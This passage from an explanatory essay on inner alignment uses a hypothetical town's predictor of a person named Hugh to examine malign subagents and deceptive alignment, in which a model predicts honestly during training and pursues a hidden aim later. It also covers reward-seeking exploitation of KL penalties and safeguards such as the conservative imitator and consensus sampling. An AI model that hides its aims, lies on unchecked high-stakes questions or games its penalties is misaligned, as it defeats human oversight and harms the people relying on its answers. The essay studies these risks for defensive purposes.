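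One of these concerns a subagent that decides which calculations the predictor should run. For the August plan, it might choose between looking at past repairs and looking at the hospital's water use. The worry is that it would seize control of the world to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent with a goal must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
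2. If a simple model and a much more complex one both explain the consequences of its past actions, the agent is unlikely to take the complex one seriously.
3. In the simple model, the subagent's actions affect only the calculation that produces the current prediction. In the complex one, they also affect the Earth, through the computer that runs the calculation.
4. The subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it finished.
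5. The simple model therefore explains everything the subagent has observed, so the subagent will not understand that its actions affect the outside world.

The fourth premise depends on reliable hardware. A calculation could in principle make a computer malfunction in a way that affects its surroundings, but engineers work hard to prevent this. A subagent that believes the simple model would also have no reason to try to cause such a malfunction.

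Cohen and Hutter argue that even if predicting Hugh requires detailed knowledge of the Earth, including the computer, that knowledge covers only what actually happens. To choose between actions, the subagent must also work out what would follow from actions it doesn't take, and for that it needs an extra rule connecting each possible action to the state of one particular machine. That rule makes the model more complex and isn't needed to predict Hugh.

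This is persuasive for a network trained only on Hugh's forms. It is less persuasive for a language model, which has been trained on text about how developers train language models and how people use their answers, and which may recognise its own output. Such a model might learn the extra rule fairly easily. Cohen and Hutter could still answer that whatever happens after a prediction is irrelevant to a subagent whose only aim is to get that prediction right. The disagreement is then about whether training could give a subagent any longer-term aim.

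A predictor of Hugh also needs some ability to plan, because Hugh plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. If the routine works out which emails Hugh would send to get a cheaper contractor, it produces a plan in the computer's memory but sends no emails. The routine would affect the world directly only if its available actions were changes to that memory, and predicting Hugh doesn't require that kind of planning.

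They also reply to Christiano's argument about the universal prior. If beings in another universe choose an important world at random and reproduce its data, a simpler hypothesis would be that the data comes from a random choice among the same important worlds, without the beings. Both hypotheses would still have to specify where in that world Hugh's ratings are. Their reply contradicts Xu's claim that the beings save bits because they already understand what "important" means, but neither side has calculated the lengths of the two hypotheses.

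### Whether training would remove a subagent

In deceptive alignment, a subagent knows that it is being trained and predicts honestly so that training won't change it, then pursues its own aim after deployment. A 2019 paper by Hubinger and others argued that this could happen. Cohen and Hutter reply that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, so those examples provide little support for a claim about systems trained to imitate.

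Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could protect itself from gradient updates. Such a network needs one part that works out what Hugh would enter and another, the subagent, that decides whether to output it. Because the subagent always outputs it during training, they expect gradient updates to replace the subagent with a fixed connection, or to reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions.

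If both parts share the same parameters, they expect the subagent to fade more gradually. They compare this to a network that identifies the subjects of pictures and the artists of audio recordings. If its developers continue training it only on pictures, it will get worse at recognising artists.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It also has a gap, because training error changes a parameter only if the parameter affects the predictions made during training. If the part that lies about August is inactive on every winter form, training doesn't correct it directly. That part might still weaken if it shares parameters with active parts, or if the developers penalise large parameters. A subagent that improves the predictions is even harder to remove, since updates would preserve whatever makes it useful.

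Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion is not enough for a preference oracle. A rating of 0.9 for the drainage is an ordinary human answer, one Hugh himself might give if he were wrong about the hospital's tanks. A network could therefore give that rating, pass for human, and still lead the town to drain the basin. Critics also point out that nobody has data on what a person would do with sudden, total power over everyone else, so good imitation in ordinary situations is weak evidence about that situation.

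The argument also covers only systems trained to imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. A network trained only on Hugh's forms would be an imitator, but if the town's developers started from a chat model, the predictor would inherit parameters shaped by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators.

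### What a good average can hide

Good average accuracy can't rule out a subagent, because the predictor's few errors may all fall on important questions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses where a predictor's errors can fall when it closely approximates an ideal mixture of hypotheses.

Suppose one training form in 100 is about August, and one August form in 100 is about draining a basin. August drainages then make up one form in 10,000. If the network's average error, compared with the ideal predictor, is only 0.001 bits per form, all of that error could fall on the August drainages. The error on each would then be

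0.001 × 10,000 = 10 bits

A network makes a 10-bit error when it gives Hugh's true answer a probability of 1/1,024 and the ideal predictor is certain of that answer. If the planner proposes only August drainages, the average error rises from 0.001 bits to 10 bits. Suwandi proves that the rarity of a situation and the rarity of an action can multiply in this way, and can do so for infinitely many environments within a single universal mixture.

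An ordinary failure to learn about August could produce the same errors, so they wouldn't show that a network contains a subagent either.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a limit on prediction error that applies even to questions unlike the training data. But the result is for Bayesian learning on neural networks, which weighs many parameter settings, while ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step. Like the limit for the universal prior, it does not specify which questions the errors occur on.

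No accepted analysis shows that training favours honest predictors over ones with hidden aims, or the reverse. Sceptics of the malign-prior argument might hope that training prefers simple networks and that honest predictors are simpler. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that finding a preference for simplicity in neural networks is only a starting point for explaining why they generalise well. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new questions. They conclude that standard testing cannot provide enough assurance of safety.

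### Whether language models resemble the ideal predictor

The malign-prior argument might seem more relevant to language models if they approximated Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) proposed that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) suggested that language models' ability to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate it.

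Some experiments fit this idea. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained transformers on random characters passed through randomly generated neural networks. The transformers did better than chance at predicting six simple kinds of data they had never seen, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. A one-week project, *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, gave GPT-2 language models 10,000 binary sequences produced by random programs. The GPT-2 models predicted the sequences much better than simple statistical models did, and nearly as well as a transformer trained for the task. But larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better, and the author couldn't tell whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work.

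A more exact test gave a less favourable result. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny simulated computer. This let them calculate the exact posterior for each question under a prior that favoured short programs. Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 sets of model predictions that included probabilities, 45 were further from the exact posterior than a baseline that treated every symbol as a random keystroke. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact posterior. Ozelim and Zenil did not tell the models which computer produced the data, so part of the gap may reflect different starting assumptions.

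Even a perfect match would be almost no evidence about malign hypotheses. Each of Ozelim and Zenil's programs had at most 13 instructions and ran for at most 1,024 steps, which is too small to simulate a universe with inhabitants. A network could learn to predict the output of such programs without using any hypothesis that contains an agent. Suwandi also notes that comparisons between transformers and Solomonoff induction don't show that any deployed model is close to the ideal.

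### Models that behave differently outside training

Experiments on trained models provide more direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues trained a loan model that hid nationality in its tone, and Williams and colleagues trained a chat model that encouraged harmful behaviour only in users who rewarded it. Both show that a network can learn to misbehave selectively. But training rewarded the misbehaviour in both cases, whereas it would not reward a malign subagent's lie about August.

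The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discussed in 2026 come closer in this respect, because nobody had rewarded the models for saying they wanted to harm people. But those models were trained on harmful examples, whereas Hugh's winter ratings are honest.

Researchers could deliberately build a closer match by training a predictor to copy Hugh's winter ratings and to output 0.9 for every August drainage, then testing it only on winter plans. If it passed, they would know that a network can learn such a rule and that the winter test can't detect it. They still wouldn't know how often training on honest forms produces such a rule, because they added the August examples themselves. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that an example can support the claim that deceptive alignment could happen, but not the claim that it is likely.

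To estimate how often ordinary training produces a subagent, researchers would have to train many predictors and search each one. If they found none in 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, even if the search never missed a subagent. The result would also be weak evidence about larger networks or different training methods.

Sceptics would have most reason to change their minds if researchers found a subagent in a predictor trained only on honest ratings. The clearest sign would be an internal process that picked out important plans nobody was going to check and shifted their ratings towards one consistent goal, which missing data alone would be unlikely to produce. People who worry about subagents would have most reason to think them less likely if a search method reliably found planted ones in blind tests, then found none in many ordinary predictors as capable as the one the town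 meant to use.

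## Asking the real human when candidate models disagree

Nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden subagent in a network. The town could manage without one if it kept several models of Hugh and asked him whenever they disagreed. A malign model that recommends draining the north basin in August would disagree with any accurate model of Hugh, so the town would ask him. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm with mathematical guarantees.

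Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, the conservative imitator, tries to act as a particular person would. Here that person is Hugh, who can approve or refuse a plan. Earlier theory assumed that the imitator could start over after a mistake, like a self-driving system that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption, which would not hold for a town with only one hospital.

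### How the imitator decides when to ask

1. The imitator starts with a list of models of Hugh, each with a prior weight. For any plan, each model gives a probability that he would approve and a probability that he would refuse.
2. Whenever Hugh answers a question himself, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It doesn't update on its own answers, so it can't treat its mistakes as evidence about him.
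3. It ranks the models by weight. It retains a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α.
4. It gives each answer the lowest probability that any retained model gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator makes a query, which means that the real Hugh answers in place of the prediction.

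Suppose three models have weights of 60%, 39% and 1%. The imitator keeps the 1% model if α is 0.001 and drops it if α is 0.05. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious.

The table shows what happens when the imitator retains only models A and B, and when it also retains model C, which assigns probability 1 to Hugh refusing.

| | Approve | Refuse | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
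| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | |
| Imitator with A and B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Imitator with A, B and C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If model C had a weight of 1%, it would hardly change a weighted average. But once the imitator retains C, the probability of a query rises from 0.1 to 0.9, regardless of C's weight.

The imitator queries Hugh because the models disagree, not because his answer is uncertain. If every model gave approval a probability of 0.5, the imitator would approve half the time, refuse half the time and never ask him.

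### A malign model on the list

In the earlier example, the malign model had 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, so the weighted average followed it. Suppose the honest model gives a 95% chance that Hugh would refuse the August drainage, while the malign model gives a 100% chance that he would approve it. The honest model has about 0.1% of the weight, so an imitator with α = 0.0001 keeps both models. It approves the drainage 5% of the time, never refuses it without asking Hugh, and asks him the other 95% of the time. If he refuses, the malign model's weight falls to zero.

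The designer doesn't need to know which model is malign, but the imitator must retain an accurate one. With α = 0.01, the imitator would drop that model and approve the drainage without asking the human.

The same rule protects against a planner that searches for the imitator's mistakes. As long as the imitator retains an accurate model, it is never more likely to approve a plan without asking Hugh than Hugh is to approve it himself. Searching millions of plans can still find plans that Hugh himself overrates, but not plans that only the imitator overrates.

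### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the accurate model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator retains this model forever with probability at least

1 − α/w

If w is 1% and α is 0.0001, the probability is at least 99%.

Their theorem on queries limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole lifetime. If θ is the probability of a query at each step and A is the number of possible answers, then

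expected sum of θ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the query probability must shrink towards zero, though the total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a limit of this kind. Hugh would then answer about 200 of the first 10,000 questions and about 2,000 of the first million.

With two answers and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 5 × 10^15, so the theorem would allow the imitator to query Hugh on every plan he ever sees. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

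Their toy example needed far fewer queries. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four yes-or-no features at random with probabilities that suit each client. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the recommendations. However, the imitator's models included the true one by design.

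The theorems also limit how far the imitator can raise the probability of something bad. Suppose Hugh would approve a dangerous plan with probability 0.001. If the imitator retains an accurate model, it approves the plan unaided with probability at most 0.001. It may also query Hugh, with probability θ, and he then approves with probability 0.001. The total is therefore at most

0.001 × (1 + θ)

Over many decisions these factors multiply. If the query probabilities over a season add up to at most 3, the chance of a bad outcome is at most e³ (about 20) times what it would be if Hugh made every decision, so an outcome that is impossible under Hugh stays impossible.

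The general theorem doesn't assume such a limit on queries, and it is much weaker. For 100 decisions with the same w and α, it guarantees that an event isn't certain only if Hugh would cause that event with a probability below roughly 10^(−1,600,000). The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely, but the town couldn't use it to work out how safe its hospital is.

### Whether an accurate model is on the list

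All the guarantees about matching Hugh assume that his true behaviour is among the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, and they leave approximately correct models to future research. They think the imitator would plausibly keep a bad event unlikely if it were unlikely under the best available model of Hugh, but they haven't proved this.

In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that can't fully reproduce an expert's behaviour. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it must interact with its surroundings to find out which ones are serious. The researchers say this situation is common, for instance because a robot and a person perceive the world differently. Similarly, Hugh may hear about a fault at the hospital from a colleague, while his predictor has only the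 written plan.

If none of the candidate models is accurate, they may all agree on a wrong answer, as predictors trained on the same wet winters could. The imitator would then find no disagreement and would not ask Hugh.

Even if the list includes an accurate model, the designer has to choose α without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but can't offer general advice on estimating w. They suggest having the person answer many questions at the start to raise the accurate model's weight. Each answer could nearly double that weight if models holding half the total weight confidently predicted a different answer. But more winter questions wouldn't help the imitator distinguish models that differ only about August.

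### Whether Hugh's answer is reliable

Asking Hugh helps only if he can give an uncorrupted answer. If the planner's misleading summary leads him to approve the drainage, his answer will count as evidence against the models that predicted a refusal. The town should also avoid showing him the models' predictions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors who saw a language model's mistaken suggestions were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, even though they had been trained to use AI.

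Frequent queries can make Hugh less reliable. The theorem about bad events assumes that his answers don't depend on which earlier questions he answered himself. But if Hugh grows less careful over a session, as Anthropic's testers did, he will answer the fiftieth query differently because of the first forty-nine, and the theorem will no longer apply.

### How many questions Hugh would have to answer

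Christiano described a case that requires a very large number of queries. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of Hugh, one accurate and 999 malign, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On one of these decisions, which nobody can identify in advance, all the malign models recommend the same disaster. On each of the others, a different malign model disagrees with the rest. Every decision therefore shows one model disagreeing with 999, and the only safe policy is to ask Hugh about all 1,000. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the accurate model, and that weight may be astronomically small.

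He raised this in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post where the paper's first author, posting as michaelcohen (2021), announced the imitator. michaelcohen replied that real evidence works much faster at first, because a single detailed observation can eliminate most of the wrong models. Later, the number of queries needed depends on how many malign models there are for each accurate one. One query is enough to stop a malign model that is certain of a wrong answer, however much weight it has.

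Christiano thought there could be far too many malign models for this to help. If models are a trillion bits long, an accurate one could easily need 100 more bits than a malign one. Adding useless bits to the malign model would then produce about 2^100 variants no longer than the accurate model. michaelcohen guessed that accurate models would be shorter, because a malign model has to compute both the true answer and when to depart from it.

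Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that makes the dependence explicit. Suppose each model predicts approval or refusal, malign models have at most 1% of the total prior weight, and the accurate model has at least 0.1%. For each plan, the predictor adds up the prior weight of the remaining models on each side. If one side leads by more than 1%, the malign models can't be responsible for the lead, and the predictor gives that side's answer. It also answers if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks Hugh and discards the models that were wrong.

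Early queries roughly halve the surviving weight, and each later one removes at least one model. If ε is the maximum malign weight and δ the minimum accurate weight, the number of queries is of the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Here that is fewer than 20. If ε/δ were 2^100, it would be about 10^30.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a person whose answers have no randomness, but he still gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He also pointed out that efficient algorithms usually run one model at a time, while this method may have to run about ε/δ of them. Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous, especially if many systems stop to ask at once. In a flood, a water system that waits for Hugh to call back could do as much damage as one that makes the wrong choice.

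### Penalties for departing from an imitator

The conservative imitator tries to match Hugh, but the town may want a planner that finds better plans than he would. During training, developers penalize such a planner for moving away from a base model that imitates people, hoping this will keep it from doing things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of its models.

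The usual penalty is the KL divergence. If the base model gives an action probability p, a planner that is certain to choose that action incurs a penalty of ln(1/p) nats. Suppose Hugh would never approve the August drainage. An imitator trained only on his winter answers doesn't have enough data to rule out approval, so it gives approval a probability of 1%. The planner can then drain the basin for a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the town could measure the penalty against Hugh himself, it would be infinite.

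The general argument uses Solomonoff induction:

1. For every model of Hugh, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some new event happens, then switches to whatever behaviour earns the most reward.
2. The event has never happened, so no data count against the longer programs. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, these programs together have at least about a millionth of the total weight.
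3. When the event happens, the planner can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour for a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. Most of this is a cost of switching. As the behaviour continues, the imitator comes to expect it, so continuing costs very little.

In Hugh's town, the new event might be the first August plan. The planner could wait for such an event unless the permitted penalty is small. The danger arises only if the reward is imperfect, so that behaviour with a nearly maximal reward is harmful.

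Extra training data offer little protection, because they only remove events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument by training a language model to play a teacher. Mixtral-8x7B, a model without post-training, played the student and also served as the base model for the penalty. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another model judged the reply to be. Each transcript was 256 tokens long, and the teacher had a total penalty budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

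With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early to establish a pattern of silence. The student then stayed silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the transcript. With 10 nats, it produced silence less reliably.

With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher can always behave in a way that the base model gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The base model seems to have overestimated how often people behave this way, and the training exploited that error.

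They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts and choose the better one.

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or 10-nat teacher | Base model | 84.7% |
| Base model or 20-nat teacher | Base model | 88.7% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher | 82.3% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, although their average penalty per token was lower. A low average penalty per token can therefore be misleading, because the teacher incurs most of the penalty when it first changes its behaviour.

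These results come from three training runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run, in which the model learned to earn much less reward. The results support the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show, but they don't show that an advanced system would wait for a new event and then seize control. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to test the full theory.

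The conservative imitator would avoid the problem in theory. If it retains an accurate model that gives approval of the August drainage a probability of zero, it does too, and the planner's penalty is infinite. More generally, the penalty measured against the conservative imitator is at least as large as the one measured against Hugh. In some situations the penalty may be too high for every action, and the planner then has to ask for help. The planner also can't carry out a brilliant plan that Hugh would never approve.

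### A planner that assumes the worst

The imitator's caution came from an earlier agent design that applies the same caution to models of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

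The agent also has a mentor, such as Hugh, who can choose an action for it. It estimates how well the mentor would do by drawing one model of him and one model of the world at random from its posterior. It defers to him if his estimated reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

Like the argument about penalties, the safety proof uses models that change when something new happens, but here they make the agent cautious. Suppose the town has never drained the north basin in August. One world-model matches the real world until someone does, then gives zero reward forever. The data can't rule this model out, and a sufficiently cautious agent keeps it. The worst-case reward for draining the basin is then zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the decision to Hugh.

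If this model has a prior weight of 0.1% and the retained models cover 99.999% of the posterior, there is at least a 99% probability that the agent will not be the first to drain the basin. Nobody has to tell the agent that the event is bad, or even describe it. But the same reasoning applies to harmless innovations, so Hugh may have to be the first to try them.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often. These results require the agent's models to include the true world and the true mentor. The agent is also practical to run only when the possible worlds are very simple.

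### Attempts at an approximation

Cohen and colleagues say that making a practical version of the conservative imitator is an open problem. An ensemble could replace the retained models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. The work on imitation cites a 2019 experiment in which a learner became more robust by deferring to a demonstrator when its ensemble disagreed, but that learner could restart after mistakes.

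Consensus sampling is a closer approximation. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models when at least some number s of them are safe but nobody knows which:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Find the probability that every model gives this answer. Average the s lowest probabilities, then divide by the average over all the models.
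3. Accept the answer with that probability. Otherwise, try again.
4. After R failed attempts, abstain.

The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability across the s safest models. With s = 1 and one attempt, the method assigns each answer the lowest probability that any model assigns it. For models A, B and C, it therefore refuses with probability 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.9, the same probabilities with which the imitator refuses and queries.

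However, consensus sampling doesn't learn from Hugh's answers. With s = 1, a single malign model can force it to abstain every time, whereas the imitator would query Hugh and reduce that model's weight. The method also needs the safe models to assign similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions and image generation, and they warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little. Low overlap should be less of a problem for a choice between "approve" and "refuse" than for a long written answer.

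*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes consensus sampling so that it abstains less often. After the last failed attempt, the algorithm either abstains or returns one of the rejected answers, depending on a coin toss. That may suit a product that has to keep working, but a preference oracle is protected by asking the human when it abstains, and this change removes some of those queries.

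*POETS* (2026) describes an ensemble of language-model policies with a shared trunk and separate branches, which uses about as much memory and computation as a standard training method. The ensemble approximates a posterior over reward functions, but the system acts on one member chosen at random, so if one of three members were malign, the system would follow it a third of the time. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains an ensemble on slightly altered copies of a person's demonstrations to estimate where that person's behaviour is uncertain. It uses this uncertainty to make a policy try a wider range of actions, whereas the conservative imitator would ask the person.

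Methods for learning from fixed datasets differ in whether they reason from the worst case. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) selects from an ensemble the world-models that predict the lowest future rewards, much as the pessimistic agent looks at the worst plausible world. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) is less cautious and averages over the ensemble.

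The most discouraging evidence concerns models that agree. *Unanimously Wrong* studied medical questions that several language models discussed over multiple rounds before reaching a consensus. The researchers tested how well different scores separated correct from incorrect consensus, using a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, the models' final level of agreement reached only 0.512, while a score based on how the consensus formed, including earlier disagreements, reached 0.696.

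When given evidence against their consensus, the groups also changed it more often if it was wrong (14.0% to 26.5% of cases) than if it was correct (3.3% to 5.5%). Hugh's town could therefore record each model's prediction before the models see one another's answers, and then test whether contrary evidence changes it. But the models in these groups had discussed their answers, so the result doesn't show how informative agreement between independent predictors would be.

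The town could test its own ensemble by withholding all of Hugh's ratings for one kind of plan, such as repairs during a pump failure. It would train each model on the remaining ratings and count how often the models agreed on an answer that Hugh's withheld ratings contradicted. In each of those cases, the town would have acted on the wrong answer without asking him.
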